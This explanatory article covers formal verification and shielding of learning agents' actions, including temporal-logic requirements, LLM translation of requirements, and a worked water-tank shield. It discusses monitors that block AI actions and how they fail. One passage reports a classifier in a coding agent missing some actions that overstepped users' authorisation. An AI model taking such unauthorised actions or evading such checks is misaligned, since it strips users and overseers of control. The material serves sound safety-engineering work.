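# Formal verification of a learning agent's actions before they are executed

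## What it means to verify an action before it is taken

Formal verification of an agent's actions is a safety technique for systems that learn their own behaviour. A separate program checks each action the agent proposes and allows it only if a proof, or an exhaustive analysis of what could happen next, shows that the system will stay within requirements people wrote beforehand. The check can work without any knowledge of how the agent chooses its actions. Most of the research concerns game-playing programs, drones, cars and robot arms, but *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, whose actions are calls to software tools.

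### The agent and its environment

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of arriving in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that bears on safety, such as a car's speed as well as its position.

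The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards.

This procedure does not rule out disasters. While learning, the agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some do harm. Once it has learned, it still aims for a high average reward, which it can achieve even if a few runs end badly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that neural policies can fail under rare conditions or when circumstances differ from those in training. The agent's actions also determine which states it meets next, so small errors can build up over a long run.

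Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 properties describing safe behaviour in 31 Atari games and found that the best agents then available violated most of them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone. Unprotected agents kept violating the safety limits during training even after their learning had converged.

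*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two main ways to obtain a guarantee: verify the policy for every possible state, or safeguard it while it runs. Verifying the policy requires analyzing the network. Even determining whether the network ever picks a forbidden action within a given region of inputs is NP-hard. In practice, as Marzari and colleagues explain, the worst-case computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network. Retraining changes the network, so the analysis has to start again. Checking one proposed action in one known state avoids the problem because it doesn't require analyzing the network.

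### The action check

Verification centers on a function of the current state *s* and the proposed action *a*. Krasowski and colleagues write it as φ(*s*, *a*), which equals 1 if the action is verified safe in that state and 0 otherwise. A 0 means only that the check found no proof that the action is safe, so the action is not necessarily dangerous.

Such a function must do more than predict the next state and check whether it breaks a requirement, because an action can break no requirement immediately and still make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the requirement is that the car never goes over the edge. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and receives a new command every tenth of a second. Ten metres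 from the edge, a check that looks one step ahead will approve "keep this speed", since the car will still be seven metres from the edge when the next command comes. But the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the speed and *b* the braking rate. That comes to 75 metres, so the car will go over the edge even if it brakes immediately. Keeping this speed for another tenth of a second is safe only if at least 75 metres remain afterwards, so the check should approve it only when the car is at least 78 metres from the edge.

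Control engineers therefore distinguish states that satisfy the requirement now from states in which the system can keep satisfying it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call these the constraint set and the safe set. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is not in the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

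The same idea gives the condition that an action check has to meet. Take the reachable set of an action to be all the states the system could be in afterwards, allowing for every disturbance (a gust of wind, a worn motor, another driver's move) that the safety model permits. The safety model is the simplified description of the environment on which the check relies. Then φ(*s*, *a*) may equal 1 only if every state in the reachable set

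- satisfies the safety requirement, and
- offers at least one action that the check would again verify as safe.

In short, an action is safe only if a safe action still exists afterwards, whatever the environment does in between.

The second condition makes the definition refer to itself, so some states must be shown to be safe independently. One solution is to compute an invariant set in advance. From every state in this set, some action keeps the system inside it. For the car, the states whose distance to the edge is at least *v*²/2*b* form such a set, because every metre travelled under full braking shortens the stopping distance by a metre. The check then only has to confirm that the whole reachable set lies inside the invariant set. Krasowski and colleagues describe a second solution, which is to predict a sequence of actions, beginning with the proposed one, and require that it end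 in a state where the system can remain safely indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car on an empty road.

### From single steps to a whole run

These two conditions are enough to turn a check on single actions into a guarantee about entire runs. The argument is by induction.

If the safety model is right and the system starts in a state that satisfies the requirement and offers at least one verified action, an agent that takes only verified actions will satisfy the requirement at every step. This follows by induction. When the agent takes a verified action at step *t*, the next state lies in that action's reachable set. By the definition of the check, this state satisfies the requirement and offers another verified action, so the same argument applies at step *t* + 1. If the task has a fixed end, the final state only has to satisfy the requirement, since no action follows it.

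The proof holds however the agent chooses among the verified actions, even if the agent is badly trained, still learning, or trying to cause an accident. This is the main attraction of the approach. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the safety analysis gets no harder when the controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes.

The same arrangement of monitor and backup works whether the commands come from a neural network or a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

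But the proof holds only if the system starts in a verified state, only verified actions reach the environment, and the safety model includes everything that actually happens. Alshiekh and colleagues build the last premise into their correctness proof for shields, which block or replace unsafe actions and are computed from a requirement and a safety model. In their construction, a violation can occur only after the environment does something the model excludes.

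### Sound checks and permissive checks

Two sets of actions are easy to confuse: those that are in fact safe in a given state, and those that the check can prove safe. With a correct check, they nest:

verified actions ⊆ safe actions ⊆ all actions

A check is sound if it never passes an unsafe action as long as its model and requirements are right. It is permissive if it passes most of the safe actions, and conservative if it does not.

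A check can be sound but useless. One that returns 0 for everything, for example, leaves no verified state from which the induction could start. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives a less extreme case. Where nothing else moves, a robot that is standing still and touching nothing can avoid collisions forever by staying put. A check that verifies only "do not move" is then sound and supports the whole induction, but the robot does no work. The paper reports a milder version of this problem in early self-driving prototypes, which took the off-ramp when they could not ensure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway.

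The opposite extreme is the best check that theory allows. Every system has a single largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. Hsu and colleagues show that a "perfect" filter exists that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of this set. Actual checks are more restrictive because the largest safe set is hard to compute, and the usual remedy is to overestimate the set of states the system could reach. The check remains sound because the overestimate includes every state that is actually reachable, so if the overestimate is safe, the real set is too. But overestimating makes the check less permissive, because it rejects some safe actions based on states that could never occur.

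Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise states that shields do not hinder safe actions. Both claims are relative to the safety model. If the model includes swerves by another aircraft that no real pilot would make, the shield will block actions that are safe in practice, even though the proof of minimal interference remains valid.

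### Hard and soft guarantees

The guarantee described so far is a hard one, meaning that the agent commits no violation, in training or in use, under any disturbance the safety model permits. Krasowski and colleagues call only methods with this guarantee "provably safe" and distinguish them from two weaker families of methods.

Probabilistic methods bound the chance of a violation instead. They typically require that the system avoid failure for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, one run in a hundred may fail even if every modelling assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues think this is acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for cars, where the worst events are rare and a statistical assessment can easily miss them. Sometimes a probabilistic guarantee is the only option because the disturbances have no useful worst-case bound.

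Soft methods do not guarantee safety. They build it into the agent's learning objective, typically by subtracting a penalty from the reward after each violation, so the agent can accept the penalty when other gains outweigh it. In an example from the overview in *Communications of the ACM*, a simulated delivery drone was penalised for crashing but still learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings where the wind could push it into a wall. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two approaches by using the same safety condition once as a penalty and once as a hard override. On a drone task, the penalised agent had a violation rate of up to 35.40%, while the agent with the override had no violations.

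Unlike verification, testing covers only some of the situations an agent might meet. A failed test proves that the agent can fail, but however many tests it passes, it may still fail in a situation that wasn't tested.

A second model that judges the agent's actions most resembles formal verification in outward form, since it too can block an action before it takes effect. The AI company Anthropic uses such a classifier in its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while human testers shown the same commands stopped 13.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what users had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The first error rate is a statistical counterpart to unsoundness, and the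 second to conservatism. A sound check has a miss rate of zero wherever its assumptions hold, which no classifier can guarantee. However, a classifier can attempt questions that nobody has formally defined, such as whether "clean up the PR" gives permission to overwrite a shared history.

### The four parts of a verified system

A system that verifies actions needs a safety requirement, a safety model, an action check and a response to rejected actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) divides work on language-model agents in nearly the same way, into specification, verification and enforcement. The safety model should be treated as a separate part because a check can be logically correct even when the model describes the environment wrongly.

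The requirement states what must never happen, in a formal language such as temporal logic, and the model describes what the environment can do. The check cannot prove that either is right. Hobbs and colleagues use the engineers' distinction between verification ("Did we build the system right?") and validation ("Did we build the right system?"). A proof answers only the first question. If the requirement omits a hazard, or the model omits a kind of wind gust, the check will pass a harmful action even though its proof is valid.

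The check must finish before the action is due, which for a fast machine may leave a few milliseconds. If it returns 0, the system needs a fallback action or controller already proved safe, or some other way to replace or rule out the agent's choice. A drone in flight can't skip a turn, because sending no command also has consequences. The induction guarantees that at least one verified action exists at that moment, but finding it in time is a separate engineering problem.

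## Writing requirements that a machine can check

Before a program can check an action against the rule "no refund before identity is verified", someone has to write the rule in a language with an exact meaning. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, is the most common choice for agents. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 used it, more than used any other formal basis.

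### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of the system as an infinite sequence of steps. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, which are simple statements such as "the agent issues a refund" or "the door is open". Each is either true or false at each step. The ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then) combine them, and temporal operators refer to later steps. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. For any formulas *A* and *B*, at step *i*:

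- X *A* ("next *A*") holds if *A* holds at step *i* + 1.
- F *A* ("eventually *A*") holds if *A* holds at step *i* or at some later step.
- G *A* ("always *A*") holds if *A* holds at step *i* and at every later step.
- *A* U *B* ("*A* until *B*") holds if *B* holds at some step *j*, no earlier than *i*, and *A* holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. Operators can be nested. If *c* means "the robot is at its charger", then F *c* requires at least one visit, G *c* requires the robot to always be there, and G F *c* requires it to keep coming back forever.

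"Until" is stronger in LTL than in everyday English, because "*A* until *B*" is true only if *B* eventually happens. If the train never stops, a passenger who keeps the door closed has still obeyed "Don't open the door until the train stops", but the LTL version is false.

### Safety and liveness

A formula expresses a safety requirement if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that violates the requirement however the run continues. For example, if a robot must never hit a wall, a run up to and including a collision is a bad prefix, because nothing the robot does later can make "never hit a wall" true.

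A liveness requirement is that something must eventually happen, such as the robot reaching its charger. No finite part of a run can violate it, because a robot that hasn't reached the charger after a thousand steps might still reach it on the next one. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) notes that any temporal logic constraint can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

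This is why checks before execution centre on safety. Such a check must accept or reject each action before it happens. For a safety requirement, it can test whether the action would complete a bad prefix or make one unavoidable. For a liveness requirement, no single action is a violation. An action can make the required event impossible, for example by draining the battery, but an agent that keeps putting the event off never takes an action that the check could reject.

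### The refund rule, right and wrong

Take a customer-service agent that makes one tool call per step. Let *r* be true at the steps where it issues a refund, and *v* at the steps where an identity check succeeds. The rule "no refund before identity is verified" then becomes

(¬*r* U *v*) ∨ G ¬*r*

In words, either the agent issues no refund until an identity check succeeds, or it never issues a refund. The second half is necessary because "until" in LTL requires *v* to happen eventually. Without it, the agent would violate the requirement when a customer only asked about opening hours, since no identity check would take place. The formula ¬*r* U *v* on its own combines the safety requirement we want with an unwanted liveness requirement, F *v*.

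Here is a plausible mistake:

G (*r* → F *v*)

This formula is wrong because it only requires that verification eventually follow every refund. Suppose an impostor asks for a refund at step 1 and the agent pays, then at step 50 the real account holder gets in touch and passes the identity check. This run satisfies the wrong formula because a successful check follows the refund, but it violates the right formula at step 1. A busy reviewer might well miss the error, since the wrong formula mentions the right two events and links them with a plausible "if–then".

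| Run | No refund until verified | Every refund eventually followed by verification |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check, then refund, then neither again | satisfied | violated |
| Refund, then identity check, then neither again | violated | satisfied |
| Neither ever happens | satisfied | satisfied |
| Refund, but never an identity check | violated | violated |

The wrong formula misclassifies both of the first two runs. It also gives an action check nothing to enforce, because it has no bad prefixes. Even in the last run, no single step violates the formula, since an identity check might still come. An action check that enforced the formula perfectly would therefore allow every refund as long as a later identity check remained possible.

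### From a formula to an automaton

The refund rule depends on history. A refund at step 9 is allowed if an identity check succeeded at step 4. An action check uses only the current state and the proposed action, so it needs a compact record of the relevant history.

An automaton provides one. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states that reads a run one step at a time and changes state according to which propositions are true. For every safety formula, there is such an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. ("Accepts" is a technical term here: when the automaton reaches an accepting state, the run has violated the requirement.) The automaton for the refund rule has three states:

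- *Unverified* is the starting state. A successful identity check leads to *verified*, a refund leads to *violated*, and anything else changes nothing.
- *Verified* is permanent. Refunds are now allowed.
- *Violated* is also permanent, and it is the only accepting state.

However long the conversation lasts, the check only has to remember which of these three states the automaton is in.

The next step is to combine the automaton with the safety model, so that each state is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *q* the state of the automaton. Whenever the environment moves, the automaton reads the propositions that are true in the new state and moves too. This turns a requirement about whole runs into a requirement about single states, which is that the system must never enter a pair in which *q* is *violated*. The two conditions for a verified action apply as before,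 with pairs in place of environment states.

The automaton also shows what the agent must avoid at each stage of a task. Manganaris and colleagues find the dead-end states, from which the task can no longer succeed, and negate the conditions on the transitions into them. In the refund example, the transition from *unverified* to *violated* has the condition *r*, so the rule at the *unverified* stage is ¬*r*. The *verified* stage has no rule because no transition leads from it to a dead end. The researchers applied the method to a robot arm reaching for goals inside a cluttered, cabinet-like space.

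Looking one transition ahead is enough for refunds, because the agent can always decline to pay. For a physical system, such as a water tank that keeps filling, the check must also rule out pairs after which a violation is unavoidable, as with the car near the cliff.

### Deadlines, probabilities and blame

LTL has no units of time, and its propositions are simply true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals, such as speed or distance, and attaches time windows to the operators. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, give the example of a car that must stay below the speed limit and keep a safe distance from other cars, while its reward encourages it to arrive quickly. With speed in kilometres per hour, distance in metres and time in seconds, one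 such requirement might be

G<sub>[0,60]</sub> (speed ≤ 50 ∧ gap ≥ 20)

which must hold at every moment of the next minute.

STL also defines a number, called the robustness value, that measures how well a run satisfies a formula. For "gap ≥ 20 throughout", this is the smallest value of gap − 20 during the window. If the smallest gap is 23 metres, the robustness is +3, and if it is 18 metres, the robustness is −2. Because the value shows both whether the run satisfies the formula and by how much, it is also useful as a training signal.

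Adding a time window can also turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Eventually return to the charger" is a liveness requirement, but "return to the charger within 30 minutes" is a safety requirement, because any violation can be detected once the 30 minutes are up. Yüksel and colleagues use deadlines of this kind to make a simulated robot visit a charging station throughout training. The check has to act early enough for the robot to meet the deadline. If the charger is ten minutes away, the robot must turn back while at least ten minutes remain.

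When outcomes are partly random, the requirement can include a probability threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write ℙ<sub>≥λ</sub>(*A*), which means that a run satisfies *A* with probability at least λ. The threshold applies to the whole run, which is much stricter than applying the same threshold to each step. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

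No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because another driver can hit it from behind while it waits at a red light. If the safety model allowed every possible behaviour by other drivers, almost no action would pass the check. The weaker requirement of "legal safety" is that the car must never cause a collision, provided that other road users follow the traffic rules. Logically, this is an if–then statement, so the guarantee lapses when another driver breaks a rule, even if the car could still avoid the crash. Designers need a further requirement for that case, or a method that repairs the broken assumption while the car is driving.

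### Translating prose into formulas

Few organisations have the expertise to write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements into it. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one planning benchmark had the right meaning.

Those figures come from a later revision of *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues), which first appeared in July 2024. Models had to translate descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input format for planning software. An algorithm then tested whether each result was equivalent to a reference version. Without examples, GPT-4o produced output that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and that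 a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on the benchmark. In many errors, the models declared types for objects in domains that had no types, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored this. The low figures therefore reflect formatting errors as well as misunderstood tasks.

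Newer models have largely solved this kind of problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, giving each model up to two chances to repair its answer. GPT-5.5 got 93% right without a worked example in the prompt and 98% with one. Claude Opus 4.7 got 100% in both cases. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 27% and 42%, close to the old range.

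However, these tasks specify a starting state and a goal, whereas a safety requirement restricts everything that happens in between. Studies of translation into LTL are more relevant, and they report lower accuracy. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. One incorrect formula required an output as soon as the system entered a mode, although the requirement implied a different timing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given five examples, wrote valid formulas 78.2% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 14.7% of the time, often because it used propositions that did not exist in the system. With a small open model, *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8% by constraining the syntax and supplying similar examples, but the share with the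 right meaning rose only to about 40%.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six more recent models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt success ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. These results are much better, but the sample is small, and even the best model got about one formula in six wrong.

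Some of the errors matter for safety. Twenty-three formulas could be true even when the system broke the rule, and in 32 cases the model had left out part of the requirement. One requirement allowed operators to override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. The models often wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, an override is permitted". An if–then statement is automatically true when its "if" part is false, so this formula is true whenever either condition holds and never forbids an override. Across all six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

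Translators can also make mistakes when they look at the system they are supposed to constrain. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a program that did not meet it, without revealing the fault. Each model wrote a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, whose specifications were often too complex to classify, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes. Some specifications accepted the faulty program, more than half of them because the model had copied the program's error. Requirements for an agent should therefore be based on what people want, not on the agent's past behaviour.

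Stronger models have appeared since most of these experiments. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of 34 articles, recommends repeating the tests with current models and judging meaning rather than syntax.

### When the requirement is wrong

When a proof is valid but the requirement is wrong, the check reports no violation in an unsafe plan. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

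A requirement that is too strict blocks useful actions, so users complain and engineers investigate. Engineers need to look deliberately for requirements that are too weak, because these cause no trouble until the harm occurs.

Some tests of a formula can be automated. When building a set of practice formulas, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) discards trivial formulas and any that no run can satisfy. In an action check, a formula that no run can satisfy would block every action, and one that every run satisfies would block none. These tests catch gross errors, but the wrong refund formula would pass both because some runs satisfy it and others don't.

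A more demanding test uses runs that people have already judged to be good or bad. Wang and colleagues measure two error rates: the share of bad runs that a specification accepts and the share of good runs that it rejects. They classed a specification that passed a faulty program as too weak if it accepted at least 60% of the bad runs and rejected at most 10% of the good ones. The table of refund runs above is a small test of this kind, and its first two rows are enough to identify the wrong formula.

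People can also check the meaning directly by translating the formula back into English. The same work on abstraction-based control uses fixed templates that turn G *A* into "always *A* holds". A template is safer than a language model, which might restate the original requirement and hide the mistake. The wrong refund formula would become something like "always, if the agent issues a refund, then eventually an identity check succeeds", and the word "eventually" should make a careful reader suspicious. For people who don't know the notation, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

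Asking a second language model to judge the translation is less reliable. Rosa and colleagues compared such a critic with their own judgement on 24 planning problems, and the two agreed on only 13. The critic accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

Even a correct formula can allow the wrong action if its propositions are badly defined. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 29 badly formulated propositions, nearly as many as the cases of missing logic. In the refund example, suppose the software sets *v* to true whenever the agent calls the identity-check tool, whether or not the customer passes. The formula is right and the proof is valid, but an impostor who fails the check still gets the money. A contract for the tool, stating what must be true after a successful call, can prevent this.

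Omissions are the hardest errors to find. The refund formula passes every test described here, but it covers only one customer. If the agent verifies Alice and then issues a refund to Bob in the same session, the automaton is already in the *verified* state and the check allows the refund. Using a separate pair of propositions for each customer fixes this, but tests will reveal the problem only if someone thinks to include a session with two customers.

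## Computing the safe actions in advance: shields from games

Looking one transition ahead was enough for the refund rule, but a physical system can reach states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues find all such states before the agent starts work. They treat the agent and its environment as opponents in a game, calculate the positions from which the agent can still avoid losing, and store the permitted actions for each position in a table called the shield.

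Engineers first built shields for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs, and later applied them to learning agents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relates shields to supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of lower-level controllers.

### The requirement and the safety model

The calculation starts from two automata. The requirement automaton moves to a *violated* state when a run breaks the requirement, as in the refund example. The safety model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, reads the agent's actions and some coarse observations of the environment, and moves to its own error state if the environment does something the model excludes. The model must allow everything the real environment can do, but it may allow more.

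The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For example, a model of a delivery drone that has to avoid buildings can leave out the temperature and the drone's destination.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and when it is closed, none do. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The agent's job is to learn how to save energy. The shield's job is to enforce this formula:

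G (level > 0) ∧ G (level < 100)
∧ G ((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close))
∧ G ((close ∧ X open) → (X X open ∧ X X X open))

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

Apart from *violated*, the requirement automaton has six states, which record how long the valve has kept its setting: open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and the same for closed. It receives only a coarse reading of the water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, or above 99. As a precaution, the two outer readings count as violations, so the water must stay between 1 and 99 litres.

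The safety model has 100 states, one for each litre of water. When the valve is open, the level can rise by 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) to 2 litres (2 in, none out) each second. When the valve is closed, the level can fall by 0 to 1 litre each second.

### The product game

Combining the two automata, as in the refund example, gives 6 × 100 = 600 pairs of states, such as "level between 3 and 4 litres, valve open for three seconds or more". Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one extra state. They add another, the "paradise state", which the system enters if the environment does something the safety model excludes. The total is 602 states.

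The agent and the environment now play a game on these states. Each second, the agent sets the valve, and the environment then picks any change in the level that the model allows. The environment wins if play ever reaches the violated state, and otherwise the agent wins. Play that reaches the paradise state counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

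Treating a water tank as an opponent covers every possible outcome. If we delete the probabilities from a Markov decision process and let an opponent choose among the possible next states, then an action that is good enough to beat the opponent is safe whatever happens. However, the shield then treats a very unlikely outcome exactly like a common one.

### Removing the losing states

The agent's winning region is the set of states from which it can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The following algorithm computes it:

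1. Let *W* contain every state except the violated state.
2. For each state in *W*, look for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in *W*.
3. Remove from *W* every state that has no such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass removes nothing. The remaining set *W* is the winning region.

In symbols, if *W*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set after *i* passes and δ(*g*, *a*) is the set of states that can follow action *a* in state *g*, then

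*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = { *g* ∈ *W*<sub>*i*</sub> : δ(*g*, *a*) ⊆ *W*<sub>*i*</sub> for some action *a* }

The algorithm always stops, because there are finitely many states and every pass except the last removes at least one. When it stops, every state in *W* has an action that is certain to keep the system in *W*, so *W* is an invariant set. It is also the largest one that avoids violations. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that the environment can force a violation within *i* steps from any state removed in the first *i* passes, so the algorithm never removes a state that the agent could have won from.

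A faster version works backwards from the violated state instead of scanning every state on every pass. Whenever it removes a state, it re-examines only the states that lead directly to it. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard version, which takes time proportional to the size of the game.

### The water tank, worked through

Suppose the level is between 3 and 4 litres, and the valve has been open long enough that the agent may close it. No requirement is in immediate danger. But if the agent closes the valve, it must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose a litre each second. The level could fall to between 2 and 3 litres, then to between 1 and 2, and then below 1.

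The algorithm finds this danger in reverse order:

- The first pass removes the state "between 1 and 2 litres, closed for two seconds". Keeping the valve closed could take the level below 1 litre, and opening it would break the three-second rule.
- The second pass removes "between 2 and 3 litres, closed for one second". The only legal action there is to keep the valve closed, which could lead to the state that the first pass removed.
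- The state "between 3 and 4 litres, open for three seconds or more" survives, because the agent can leave the valve open. But closing the valve is no longer a safe action there.

After the agent closes the valve, the level can fall by 3 litres before the agent may reopen the valve. The level must still be at least 1 litre at that point, so the agent may close the valve only when the level is 4 litres or more.

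The upper limit follows in the same way. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The level must not exceed 99 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 99 − 6 = 93 litres. From exactly 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99 before the agent can close the valve and stop the rise.

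The shield's table lists, for each state, every action whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region. For the tank, it comes down to four lines:

| Current valve setting | Agent may choose "closed" | Agent may choose "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for three seconds or more | at 2 litres or more | at 93 litres or less |
| Open for three seconds or more | at 4 litres or more | at 97 litres or less |
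| Closed for less than three seconds | always | never |
| Open for less than three seconds | never | always |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4 litres. The other two limits come from the same arithmetic for a single second, since the tank can lose 1 litre with the valve closed, or gain 2 litres with it open, before the next decision.

While the agent runs, the shield only has to track the current state and look up its row in the table. It can give the agent the list of permitted actions before the agent chooses, or wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it isn't on the list.

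The coarse level readings make this shield slightly stricter than the written requirement. A tank at 93.5 litres could take another 6 litres and still hold less than 100, but the shield won't allow the valve to open at that level.

Sometimes the algorithm removes the starting state, in which case no shield exists. For example, if the valve had to keep each setting for fifty seconds, one opening could add 100 litres, which is the tank's whole capacity. The agent couldn't keep the valve closed forever either, because the tank could run dry. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the requirements in such cases, if possible.

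### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about shields built in this way.

The correctness theorem is that every run of the shielded system satisfies the requirement and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof applies the induction from the first section to the winning region.

This theorem assumes that the model allows everything the real environment can do. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the level to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed. The theorem still holds if the model allows more than the environment can do.

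By the minimal interference theorem, the shield blocks an action only if there is at least one environment, consistent with the safety model and everything observed so far, in which taking the action would create a real chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment by giving every outcome the model allows the same positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if an opponent could force a violation after it is taken. Since the requirement is a safety requirement, the violation would come after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of allowed outcomes has a positive probability in the constructed environment. So a shield that permitted the action couldn't guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

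A shield's interference is minimal only relative to the safety model. If the pump never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, then opening the valve at 94 litres raises the level to at most 98.5 litres. The shield still blocks this action, because the model allows for a flow of 2 litres per second. An engineer who measured the pump and tightened the model would get a more permissive shield, but the guarantee would then depend on the measurement.

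*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes minimal interference in terms of strategies, which are rules that give the permitted actions for each history. A strategy is maximally permissive if it allows every run that any winning strategy would allow. A game with a safety requirement always has such a strategy if the agent can win. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive when the requirement only limits the probability of a violation.

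### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks, using a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Every shield for which they reported a time took 2 seconds or less to compute.

In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded robot never broke a rule and tended to learn faster than the unshielded one. An unshielded robot trained with heavy penalties instead never reached the top score.

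In a larger grid with a moving opponent, the shield took only 0.6 seconds to compute, but its effect on learning depended on its setup. The robot learned the best path only when it submitted its three highest-ranked actions, so that the shield could pick the first safe one, and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. With penalties, or with only one action submitted at a time, it settled on a worse path.

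In the driving task, a neural network learned to steer a car clockwise around a block. The shield also took 2 seconds to compute, and its only input was a signal showing on which sides the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. For the water tank, the shield took less than a second to compute. Agents learned an optimal policy with or without it, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

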